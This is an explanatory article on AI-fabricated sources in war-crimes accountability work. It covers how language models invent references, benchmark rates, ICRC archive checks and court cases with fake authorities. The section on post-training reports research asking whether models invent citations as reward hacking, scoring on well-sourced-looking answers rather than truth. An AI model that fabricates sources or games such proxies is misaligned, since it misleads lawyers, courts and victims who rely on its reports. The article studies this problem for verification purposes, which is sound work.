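# AI-fabricated sources in international humanitarian law and war-crimes accountability

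## Sources in war-crimes accountability work and the ways they can be false

International humanitarian law, also known as the law of war, is the set of rules meant to reduce the harm that wars do. It protects people who take no part in the fighting or no longer do (civilians, medics, aid workers, wounded soldiers, prisoners) and restricts the weapons and methods that the warring sides may use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives this definition in its *Frequently asked questions*. Most of the rules are in treaties, particularly the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

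A serious breach of international humanitarian law can be a war crime, for which a person can go to prison. Accountability work means recording what happened, finding out who did it, arguing about what the law requires, and trying the suspects. Almost none of the people who do this work saw the breach happen, so they depend on sources. Their sources for the law are treaties and earlier judgments, and their sources for the facts are witness statements, photographs, videos, satellite images and official documents.

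A fabricated source is a document, citation, quotation or recording that does not exist, or that does not record what someone says it records. People fabricated sources long before AI, but AI has made it cheaper. Just Security's *Truth, Trust, and AI* pointed out that realistic pictures of events that never occurred once required something like a Hollywood studio, but later could be made by anyone with $20 a month. A language model, an AI system that generates text, can now also invent a source when nobody wanted it to.

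### Who does the work

Civil-society groups are often the first to reach evidence, at least online. White (2023), in *Closing cases with open-source*, lists Bellingcat, the Syrian Archive and the Commission for International Justice and Accountability among the organisations that run open-source investigations, which use publicly available material such as social media posts and satellite images. The Syrian Archive copies relevant posts so that they survive if a platform deletes them.

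The United Nations (UN) sets up commissions of inquiry and fact-finding missions, which report on whether violations occurred, and investigative mechanisms, which build files for later criminal trials. It has created mechanisms for Syria, Iraq and Myanmar, and has had a commission of inquiry for Ukraine since 2022. None of these bodies can prosecute. When White wrote, the Syrian mechanism could not enter Syria and worked entirely from digital evidence and material from cooperating people and groups.

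National authorities have primary responsibility for prosecution. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague steps in only when states are unwilling or unable to act genuinely, according to *The crimes*, an introductory page on its website. The court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), also in The Hague, hears disputes between states and does not imprison anyone. On 19 November 2026, it held that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya minority in 2017. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), a guide to the judgment, gives the vote as nine to six. The court had never before condemned a state for genocide, AFP reported in *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). In its earlier Bosnian case, it had held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent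 and punish genocide.

### One allegation, from a phone to a courtroom

Suppose a missile hits a hospital. Intentionally directing an attack against a hospital is a war crime, so the damage proves only part of the case. Prosecutors must also show who fired the missile and that they meant to hit the hospital.

A man across the street films the smoke and posts the clip. Lawyers call this user-generated evidence, meaning material that ordinary people record on their own devices and that may end up in legal proceedings. The source at this point is a video file, which may or may not include data on when and where it was recorded.

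A few days later, a local documenter interviews a nurse. *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions*, the UN human rights office's guidance for its own investigators, shows what a careful interview involves. The interviewer asks how the nurse knows what she describes, because she may have seen it or heard it from a colleague. He asks who else was there and whether she has medical records or photographs. If she has a video, he watches it with her and asks her to explain it.

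A non-governmental organisation (NGO) then publishes a report that cites the clip, the nurse under a code name, and satellite images of the building before and after. The report probably also cites a treaty article and a couple of court judgments.

A UN inquiry uses the report as a lead. Its investigators visit the site if they can, look for more witnesses, and ask a weapons expert about the fragments. They may also find military papers in an abandoned barracks. The UN guidance warns of "spurious or planted documents" left to mislead them, and suggests consulting a local person who knows what such papers look like and would notice a missing stamp or a signature in the wrong place.

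Finally, prosecutors use these sources. The Coalition for the ICC's *ICC preliminary examinations* explains that an examination can begin with information sent in by individuals or NGOs. *The OTP and ICC Can Take Advantage of Open Source Evidence*, by Jay Aronson and Enrique Piracés (ICC Forum, 2020), observes that the court's own investigators are never the first to reach a crime scene and sometimes arrive years late. They therefore receive much of what other people collected. At trial, the prosecution will want the nurse in person, the original clip, and a chain of custody, which is the record of who held the file and what they did to it, from collection to court.

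The Rohingya case followed a similar path but ended up at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The Gambia brought the case and relied on reports by a UN fact-finding mission, the UN's Myanmar mechanism (IIMM) and satellite imagery, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*. The NGO Fortify Rights (2026) had been giving The Gambia evidence since 2019 and, by its own count, was mentioned 133 times in the January 2026 hearings. Only five people testified in person: three witnesses and an expert for The Gambia, and one witness for Myanmar, according to the IIMM's page on the case, *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*. In the ICJ's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the judges separately considered the weight of oral testimony, written statements, the mission's reports and the mechanism's reports.

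### How much proof, and when

The bodies along this path do not ask for the same amount of proof.

| Decision | Usual standard |
|---|---|
| A UN inquiry finds that an incident occurred | "Reasonable suspicion" or "reasonable grounds to believe"; less often, a balance of probabilities |
| ICC judges issue an arrest warrant | "Reasonable grounds to believe" that the person committed the crime |
| ICC judges confirm the charges and send the case to trial | "Substantial grounds to believe" |
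| ICC judges convict | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |
| ICJ judges find that a state committed genocide | Evidence that leaves them "fully convinced" |

The lower standard of proof for inquiries is deliberate. The Geneva Academy wrote in 2011 that the criminal standard "has no place in commissions of inquiry", since commissions do not decide anyone's guilt. Aksenova and Bergsmo note that a trial deals strictly with individual criminal responsibility, while fact-finding missions have many different aims. They add that several missions, including those on the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, led to the creation of courts. The UN commission on Syria, for instance, described an incident in its report once it had a reliable body of evidence that was consistent with other information. That seems a sensible rule for deciding what to investigate further, but too weak for convicting someone of a crime.

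A source can be good enough at one stage and too weak at the next, which is fine as long as readers remember which stage they are reading about. The Rohingya judgment shows how much can depend on the standard of proof. According to the guide to the ruling, the six dissenting judges had no doubt that Myanmar's forces committed serious human rights violations. They dissented because they thought forced displacement or collective punishment could also reasonably explain the violence, so the intent to destroy the group had not been proved.

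At the International Criminal Court, a false item of evidence could get past the same judges twice before anyone cross-examines the person it came from. Under the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, a prosecutor applying for a warrant supplies a summary of the evidence. At the confirmation hearing, the suspect can challenge that evidence, but the prosecutor may rely on documents or summaries and need not call the witnesses. The Pre-Trial Chamber decides both whether to issue the warrant and whether to confirm the charges.

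### One error that looks like several sources

In the hospital example, the clip might really show a different hospital in a different year. If the NGO didn't notice, a newspaper might report the NGO's findings, and a UN inquiry might cite both. An analyst in a prosecutor's office could then count the video, the NGO report, the press report and the UN report as four sources, even though all three reports rely on the same misidentified video.

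Corroboration means support for a fact from a separate and independent source, and its value comes almost entirely from that independence. If three sources each have a one in ten chance of being wrong about a fact, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand when their errors are independent, but still one in ten when two of them copied the third. The file looks the same in both cases.

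In *Nicaragua v. United States*, where the evidence included many press articles, the International Court of Justice (1986) warned that widespread reports of a fact may turn out to derive from a single source. In that case, the court held, the reports have "no greater value as evidence than the original source", however many there are.

UN investigators should aim to corroborate each piece of information with two other independent and reliable sources, or with one if the first source is itself reliable and first-hand. This rule ought to prevent them from counting the same evidence twice, but the UN guidance also accepts second-hand accounts from credible sources, such as an experienced NGO, as a form of corroboration. An NGO's account provides independent support for a video clip if the NGO talked to its own witnesses, but not if it relied on the same clip.

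Anonymity makes it harder to spot when several reports rely on the same witness. Inquiries hide witnesses' names because they might be killed, and the Geneva Academy noted that parallel inquiries may well interview the same people several times. A reader who meets "Witness 14" in one report and "a nurse, aged 32" in another cannot tell whether they are two people. An analysis by Just Security describes Myanmar's complaint about The Gambia's use of UN reports that rest on anonymised witnesses. *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that Myanmar's lawyers also warned the ICJ against handing its job to non-judicial bodies. Myanmar lost, and it had obvious reasons to make these arguments, but it is still fair to ask how many different people a set of reports relies on.

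People can also use AI to make fabricated sources look independent of each other. Generators can depict one invented event from several angles, as if several bystanders had filmed it, which is the kind of corroboration investigators hope to find. Rewald, Simon and colleagues, in *When Tech Disrupts Faster Than Rules Adapt*, add that bad actors can cheaply produce online personas with coherent posting histories. They are describing what the tools can do, not a case in which a court was deceived.

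### Five ways for a source to be false

It helps to ask what exactly is false about a false source, because a check that catches one kind may wave another through.

- **An invented reference** is a citation or archive number that a language model has produced and that matches no real item. People often call it a hallucinated citation. A memo on the hospital strike cites a judgment, complete with case number and paragraph, and no court ever gave it. Looking it up exposes it, provided that somebody does.
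- **A false quotation from a real document** survives that check. The judgment exists, the case number is right, and the quoted sentence is nowhere in it. Somebody has to open the judgment and search for the words.
- **A synthetic recording** is an image, audio clip or video that AI has generated. No camera or microphone was there. It becomes a deepfake when it passes as a real recording (some writers keep that word for fakes that show a particular person saying or doing something).
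- **A real recording altered by AI** starts with a real event. Then someone removes a vehicle, adds a weapon, or leaves the pictures alone and replaces the sound. Most of what the viewer sees may be true.
- **A real recording with a false caption** has nothing wrong with it except the claim about what it shows. The clip of the wrong hospital belongs here. A forensic examination of the file will find no manipulation, because there is none.

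Any of these can be accidental or deliberate. An analyst who asks a chatbot for precedents and pastes in one that does not exist has been careless but did not intend to deceive anyone. Someone who generates a video to frame an army has made a forgery, a fake intended to pass as genuine. Many cases are mixed, as when a propagandist writes a false caption and an NGO repeats it in good faith.

During the war in eastern Ukraine, investigators used a picture from a Russian soldier's social media profile to place him and his unit at the site of artillery attacks in 2014. Two versions of the picture existed, one with a number visible on a tank behind him and one without. Russia presented the difference to the European Court of Human Rights as a sign of fakery. According to Just Security, the soldier had replaced his own profile picture with the edited version, so the alteration was real but had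 not been made by the people relying on the photograph.

Whether a false source is accidental or deliberate affects how it can be detected as well as who is to blame. A routine search of the court's database will usually expose a reference invented by accident, because nobody designed it to survive one. A forger knows about that search and prepares for it. Checking for missing stamps works against a careless forger, but less well against one who has a genuine document to copy.

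### Where AI touches evidence

Rewald and colleagues divide "AI-affected evidence" into three types. AI-generated evidence is entirely synthetic, like a deepfake. AI-modified evidence is real material that someone has altered with AI, for example by sharpening a grainy image. AI-surfaced evidence is material that investigators found or collected with AI tools, such as software that searches thousands of videos for a particular object.

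This division and the list of false sources classify different things, though they are easy to confuse. The ICC prosecutor's online submission system uses machine learning to review and sort submissions, according to White, so a genuine clip of the hospital could count as AI-surfaced. The clip of the wrong hospital may never have passed through an AI system. An invented reference in a legal brief is AI-generated text, but it misleads the judge about the law and is not evidence of any fact about the strike.

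Rewald and colleagues propose that investigators record a "chain of generation" as well as the chain of custody for material that AI generated or altered before it was collected. This record would cover such things as the model, the prompts and the training data. The need is perhaps clearest with AI-modified images, because even an investigator acting in good faith can introduce a false detail. For example, an investigator might sharpen a blurred frame until a number appears on an aircraft's tail. The aircraft and the original footage are real, but the software may have added a number that the camera never recorded.

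## How language models invent references and archival records

A language model produces a citation the way it produces any other text, by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Suppose the lawyer writing the memo on the hospital strike asks a chatbot for a judgment on attacks against hospitals. The model starts with a court, then adds a case name that suits the court, a year that suits the case, and a paragraph number. Unless the chatbot has a search tool, it does this without looking the judgment up.

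A language model usually cites a famous case correctly because its training text contained the case name, court and year together many times, making the correct continuation the most likely one. But a citation may need a detail that the training text mentioned once or never, such as paragraph 412 of a trial decision. The model has learned from many other citations that a paragraph number belongs there and roughly how large it should be, so it produces a plausible number that may be wrong.

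Invented references therefore tend to contain real parts. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early test by Walters and Wilder, who found that fabricated citations often paired real authors' names with nonexistent titles. A reader who recognises the author may well check no further.

### Why rare facts go wrong

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this intuition into a mathematical argument. They start with a task that is easier than writing, which is sorting true statements from false ones. A model that sorts badly will also write badly, because writing a true statement means picking it out from all the plausible false ones. If half the statements to be sorted are true and half are random errors, then:

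error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The last two terms are usually small. The fraction is the number of valid answers to a question divided by the number of plausible wrong ones, so it is tiny when one paragraph number is right and hundreds are wrong. The term δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of its training text, and ordinary training on text pushes it towards zero. So if a model can do no better than chance at telling whether a certain kind of citation is real, its sorting error is about one half, and nearly every citation of that kind it writes will be wrong.

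Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their example. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only on that text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's estimate that when many items in a sample appear only once, many more have probably not appeared at all.

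"Why Language Models Hallucinate", a 2025 paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues, describes a test from May 2025 in which three popular chatbots, without web search, gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all wrong. Archive files pose a similar problem, because a file's number may have appeared in only a single footnote of a single book.

Kalai and colleagues do not think invention is inevitable, because a program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything. Their bound applies to base models, which have only learned to imitate text. Developers then train these models further, in a stage called post-training, partly to stop them from stating falsehoods with confidence. Models still invent references after this stage.

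### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame fabrication on the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one in ten chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave some.

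"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the required confidence is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. When t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) A guess with a 50% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so the model does better to say "I don't know".

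| Chance that the guess is right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | −1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing always has a better expected score than leaving a blank. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, guessing improves the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. A war-crimes lawyer would probably want a stricter threshold, because an invented precedent can discredit a whole brief, while a missing one adds an hour of library research. A 90% threshold requires a penalty of nine points.

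This argument about incentives doesn't by itself show that post-training makes models invent citations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested that more directly by comparing open-weight models (which anyone can download) at different stages of training. The 900 test questions covered US case law, science and medicine, and a third had no correct citation. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it.

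When Naboulsi changed only the question, by asking for citations, fabrication rose sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models overall. The effect was 47.8 percentage points larger in the post-trained models. Asking only for a longer answer did not produce the same rise.

Reward hacking, the phrase in Naboulsi's title, means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse at the goal itself. Here the stand-in would be an answer that looks well sourced. Naboulsi concluded that this explanation was possible but unproven. Fabrication did not rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, although the study had predicted it would, and the models may have just been following the request for citations. Whatever the cause, it seems risky to ask a model for sources when it cannot look anything up. The models were fairly small, though, and fabrication rates for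 the leading commercial systems could be quite different.

Newer models may also cite more. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared 2025 and 2026 models from three Chinese model families and found that the newer ones gave far more citations and more fakes per response, even where the share of citations that were fake had not grown. The paper conjectures that developers now train models to search and cite, and that a model without its search tool still cites sources but makes up what it would have retrieved.

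### What archivists see

Archivists receive requests for material that language models have invented. The ICRC's *Important notice* warned that chatbots may make up catalogue numbers, describe documents that nobody wrote, and send people to "platforms that have never existed". Vergano's report for Scientific American, *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, named two of the inventions, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository, which both sound like places where a war-crimes researcher would look.

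The Library of Virginia told Vergano that it estimated ChatGPT had generated 15% of its emailed reference questions. Only some of these questions contained invented references. The library planned to ask researchers to check their sources first and to disclose any that came from AI. It also expected to limit the time its staff spend verifying references, which will leave some genuine ones unchecked.

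The ICRC added that a failed search "does not mean that the ICRC is withholding information". Someone looking for a relative who disappeared in a prison camp might, for example, ask a chatbot and get the number of a nonexistent ICRC report on that camp. When the archive cannot produce the report, they may find a cover-up more plausible than a software error.

### Whether a chatbot can admit that it found nothing

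Current models sometimes decline to give a reference, contrary to the same notice, which states that generative AI tools always produce an answer and "cannot indicate that no information exists". In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to supply a reference missing from a medical text. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time, on the grounds that it could not give reliable details. But 24 of the 26 models declined in fewer than 3% of responses, and when Opus 4.8 did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated.

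Models have also improved on a test scored roughly the way Kalai and colleagues recommend. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) asks factual questions and deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. Scores run from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. In the first round, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, the best model scored 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the autumn 2026 version, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, even though the testers had removed questions that had become too easy.

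Another model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a "hallucination rate" of 4% on that version, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and a partial answer or none to the rest. The rate is not the share of all its answers that were wrong. The model was far from always producing an answer.

A narrower version of the ICRC's warning still holds. A chatbot without search may be unable to identify a file, but it has no basis for saying that the file doesn't exist. A chatbot with search can report that it found nothing online, but this is weak evidence that a file is absent from a paper archive in Geneva.

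### How often models invent references

Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages, asked the models to supply the missing reference without web search, and searched four bibliographic indexes for every title. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, gave GPT-5.5 an easier task. It had to suggest 20 relevant references for each of 1,000 papers, so it could choose works that appeared often in its training data. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models.

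Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked mainly at systems with web search and checked the web addresses those systems cited. They counted an address as hallucinated if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy of it.

| Test | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
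| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models, no search | 10.2% to 98.4% of responses fabricated; 35.3% across the five models released in 2026 |
| Mobini and colleagues | GPT-5.5, no search | No acceptable match for 12.4% of references at low reasoning effort, 6.8% at high effort |
| *GhostCite* | 13 models | 14% to 95% of citations invalid |
| Rao and colleagues | Ten search models and research agents | 3% to 13% of web addresses hallucinated |
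| Rao and colleagues | Three search models with a link checker | Under 1% of web addresses confirmed dead |

The rows measure different things, so the gap between the first and the fourth does not show the effect of search. *GhostCite* compared models with and without online search and found no consistent difference. In tests by Rao and colleagues, "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, hallucinated 10.7% of their web addresses, against 4.8% for simpler search systems. A long list of links therefore does not mean that the links were carefully checked. Most of the systems tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest models in the table came out by about mid-2026, so current ones may well do better.

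*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that a model connected to a database can retrieve the right record and still corrupt the details while processing the results. Copying the whole record directly from the database is safer.

The link checker, which tests each address and lets the model replace bad ones, helped a lot. For GPT-5.1, the share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. For two of the three models, though, about a fifth of the addresses still could not be classified, for reasons such as paywalls and blocks on bots. In an earlier trial, a small model called the checker but kept proposing addresses the checker had already flagged. A working link also shows only that a page exists, not that it supports the claim.

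References to real papers can also contain errors. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, the journal was correct in 97.1% of the references that led to a real paper, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. The models typically kept the first author and invented the others. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6% of its responses.

Many invented references end up in print. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. This weakens the common check of searching for a reference's title, because the search may now turn up a published paper that cites the invented work.

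No published test seems to measure how often models invent citations in international humanitarian law. *WARBENCH* (2026) is related, but it uses military scenarios to find models' blind spots about the law. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) offers a pilot method for the neighbouring field of human rights. The argument about rare facts suggests that models would do well on the text of the Geneva Conventions, which many documents repeat, and much worse on paragraph numbers in minor decisions or on unpublished reports. This is a guess that should be tested.

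The closest evidence from law is about detecting citation errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested AI agents on legal texts with planted errors like those that have already embarrassed lawyers in court. All but one of the models found more than 80% of the non-existent cases, but none could reliably detect a wrong page reference, largely because the page numbers of many cases are available only in paid databases. Archival references pose the same problem, because the checker usually cannot see the original record.

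### Why archives are the hard case

A published judgment exists in many copies, and anyone can look for it in a public database, whereas an archive file usually has only one copy. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". Archive searches can expose a fake, as Bahrain's did in its dispute with Qatar at the International Court of Justice, but they require time and access to the archives.

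A search for a genuine record in the ICRC's archives can fail for many reasons. The archives hold about 18,000 linear metres of textual records, and the general archives are open only up to 1975, by appointment. According to the Graduate Institute in Geneva, the access rules close general files for 50 years and the tracing agency's files, which concern individual prisoners and missing people, for 70. In practice the general files open in blocks, and the ICRC plans to release those from 1976 to 1985 in 2035. Until then an outsider cannot check a reference to a 1979 file, but anyone who cites one should be able to explain how they got access.

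The ICRC archive catalogue offers no quick way to find a document. The ICRC archivists explain in a history of their finding aids that a search for "detention" finds only series and bundles with that word in their titles. Archivists stopped listing documents individually in 1951, so a letter from 1968 may have no entry of its own anywhere. Many series titles are in French, and files from the delegations in Tokyo or Tel Aviv may well contain documents in other languages.

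A genuine reference can also stop leading to its document. The archivists once created a reference, B G 100, then abandoned it and moved its documents to B G 009. A footnote citing B G 100 from that brief period would look invented today. In 1951 an official complained that staff were taking documents from the files and cutting some of them up, so a correct reference might also lead to a folder that no longer contains the document.

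Since January 2026, the ICRC has also been sending whole archival series away for digitisation, so they will be missing from the reading room for months. It hopes to have an online platform by the end of 2027.

### A made-up reference, checked

Suppose a chatbot gives a researcher this reference:

> ACICR B AG 013-777, "Report on a visit to the detention camp at Port Selim", 9 May 1968

**The camp, the report and the number 777 in this reference are made up for this example.** The archive, the series B AG 013, and the rules and dates below are real.

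1. **Does this part of the archive exist?** ACICR stands for the ICRC archives, and B AG for the general files. Open Jerusalem's *General Archives*, a catalogue entry, describes B AG as 172 series with files from 1950 to 1997. A report from 1968 fits, and it is old enough to be open. But a model could easily pick up this much from footnotes.

2. **Does the subject number fit?** In most B AG references the first number stands for a subject. Series 013 covers political, religious and cultural questions and work for peace, which is an odd home for a report on a camp. It isn't an impossible one, because typists marked each document with the numbers of all its subjects and filed copies under each.

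3. **Does the second number fit?** It should be a code for a country or region. Say that 777 is not in the inventory. The ICRC dropped and replaced some codes over the years, so the researcher asks an archivist about older ones. A typing error is possible too.

4. **Does the catalogue list the report?** The researcher tries "Port Selim", then "detention", then the French terms, and finds nothing. This proves little, because the catalogue describes bundles and the report could be inside one with a dull title.

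5. **Can anyone open the file?** Not yet. According to the ICRC list of withdrawn series, B AG 013 is due back in April 2027, and there is no microfilm.

6. **Is there another route?** The researcher can look for a book or article that cites the report, and ask whether the government that ran the camp kept a copy. It is also worth asking the chatbot where it found the reference, and asking again in a fresh conversation. If the date or title changes, that is a bad sign, although an answer that stays the same is not proof.

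In December 2026, the reference remains unverified. The mismatched subject and the unknown code make it likely that the chatbot invented it, but no one has checked the box. The researcher should leave the reference out of any report or pleading, keep a note of the checks, and order the file when it returns. If the archivist then finds neither the code nor the report, the researcher can reasonably treat the reference as invented. If the archivist finds the report, someone still has to read it, because the chatbot may have cited a real file for a finding that the ICRC's delegates never made.

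## Invented authorities in court filings and advocacy reports

Lawyers support their arguments by citing authorities, the statutes, treaties and earlier judgments that set out or explain a rule. Most are much easier to check than a file in a Geneva archive, yet courts keep receiving invented ones. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts around the world have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material.

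Several people handle an invented authority before it reaches a judge. Suppose a junior researcher on the hospital case asks a chatbot for a precedent and pastes the answer into a memo. A lawyer copies the memo into a brief, a senior lawyer signs the brief, the other side reads it, and the judge's staff prepare for the hearing. Any of them could catch the false precedent by looking it up, which takes a few minutes, but each can easily assume that somebody else has done it.

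### Five nonexistent cases in a housing claim

In the High Court case *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a man sued the council because it had not given him somewhere to stay while it reviewed his housing case. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist. She gave one of them, *El Gendi*, the reference number of a real dispute over a charity's business rates.

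The barrister also cited the fake cases to support a mistaken claim that the Housing Act requires a council to house someone during a review. The Act says only that the council "may" do so.

The law centre that had hired the barrister did not usually check barristers' citations, so it did not check hers. The council's solicitor checked them and wrote on 4 February 2025 that he could not find the five cases. Two weeks later, after more searches, he wrote that they did not exist. The law centre's reply, which the barrister drafted, called the problem "cosmetic errors". The solicitor in charge approved the reply after changing "I" and "me" to "we". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each and had the matter referred to their regulators.

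Nobody established where the five fake cases put before the court in *Ayinde* came from, so there is no proof that a language model wrote them. The barrister denied using AI tools for her research, though she later said that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The High Court thought that she had either put in fake citations on purpose or used AI and denied it untruthfully. Either would be contempt of court, but the judges chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because a summary hearing could not easily settle the facts.

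The judges heard a second case alongside it, in which a client had done legal research with AI and his solicitor had used it without checking it. Stephenson Harwood's *Law and error* recounts that they referred the solicitor to his regulator. They held that the duty to check also covers lawyers who rely on research that someone else did with AI. In war-crimes work, that research might come from a victims' association or a student at a university law clinic.

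### A joint submission that neither side checked

In August 2025 Justice James Elliott of the Supreme Court of Victoria, Australia, needed to know whether he had the power to hold a boy accused of murder in a youth justice centre. He invited the defence and the prosecution to agree on an answer if they could. *Bipartisan Submissions in a Criminal Trial Infected with Hallucinating AI* (Meredith, 2025) reproduces the judge's account of the submissions he received.

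The defence wrote the submission with the help of AI. It checked the first citations, found them accurate, and assumed that the later ones were too. The prosecution's barristers and solicitors read the draft and approved it. They later said they had not checked it because they agreed with its conclusion.

The judge's legal assistants could not find some of the cited material, including quotations from decisions of their own court. When they asked for copies, the defence admitted that the cases did not exist. The corrected version it sent the same day cited legislation that did not exist, and a provision that parliament had supposedly added to the Act and then repealed. The errors delayed the case by 24 hours, CBS News reported, before the judge found the boy not guilty of murder because of mental impairment.

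Courts rely heavily on opponents to catch each other's mistakes, as happened in *Ayinde*. In Victoria the two sides wanted the same outcome, so neither had much reason to check the other's filings. The same problem could arise in a war-crimes trial, where the prosecution and defence sometimes agree on a point to save time.

A partial check like the defence's can miss every invented citation. If a brief has 30 citations and three are invented, someone who looks up five at random has about a 57% chance of missing all three. Looking up 15 still leaves a chance of about 11%. Checking from the top is worse than choosing at random if the drafter took more care over the first page than the last.

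### A prosecutor's imaginary precedent

In England in 2026, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) cited a nonexistent case when deciding whether to continue prosecuting a boy for something he had allegedly done at the age of 11. Her written record of the decision, dated 21 April, referred three times to *R v J*, supposedly a 2024 Court of Appeal judgment. Her superior confirmed the decision six days later. The CPS did not disclose the record to the defence until 7 October, and the boy's lawyers then found that there was no such case, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026).

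The prosecutor said she had meant a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles she had taken from *R v J* were not in that decision either. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, quotes the judges, who called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference. The issue for them was whether the principles themselves were wrong in law, and they had already rejected the arguments for that view.

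The Guardian understood that the fictional case came from an AI summary produced by an internet search. The judgment does not mention AI, and the CPS said only that the error came from legal research on the internet. The CPS had also admitted to citing nonexistent cases in an extradition appeal, where the errors were discovered before the hearing.

The judges' approach makes sense, since a correct rule is still correct when someone cites it badly. The barrister in *Ayinde* made a similar argument, comparing her citations to a tin with the wrong label and the right contents. The court thought this entirely missed the point, but it was considering her conduct. The approach is less reassuring when nobody tests the rule. A prosecutor's office decides in internal memos which incidents to investigate, and a memo that wrongly concludes that an attack was lawful may end the inquiry. No defence lawyer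 will read that memo, and the victims probably won't either.

### Expert reports

Experts can also bring false citations into court, and lawyers are less likely to notice them because they are to scientific papers. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Minnesota hired Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies AI and communication, to help defend its law on deepfakes. He wrote bullet points and asked GPT-4o, a language model, to turn them into paragraphs. According to the law firm Dechert (2024), he had left "[cite]" in the text as a reminder to add references later, but GPT-4o filled in references itself.

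Hancock's declaration went to the court with three citation errors he hadn't noticed, including two citations to studies that do not exist. Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025) points out that one of the placeholders was meant for an article of his own. He still stood by the statements that the references were supposed to support.

The judge excluded the whole declaration in January 2025. She wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this court", as quoted in Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* (2025). She did not object to the use of AI for research. But she held that lawyers may now have to ask their experts whether they used AI, according to Legal AI Governance's *Kohls v. Ellison*, an entry in an online tracker.

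Asking the expert about a false citation will not help if the lawyer introduced it. In a federal case in Washington state, a lawyer eventually conceded that she had helped prepare her experts' reports and that two AI tools had generated the inaccurate citations, which the experts had apparently not verified. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) reports that the court found one expert's opinions inherently unreliable because of the citations and excluded that expert's report.

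War-crimes trials need experts on subjects such as weapons, satellite images and injuries. Judges can look up the law themselves, but they cannot easily redo an analysis of missile fragments, so they have to decide how far to trust the expert who did it. One invented footnote gives the other side a good reason to argue that the expert should not be trusted at all. Excluding the report may be the right response, but in the hospital case it could remove the only evidence of who fired the missile, which would harm people who had nothing to do with the footnote.

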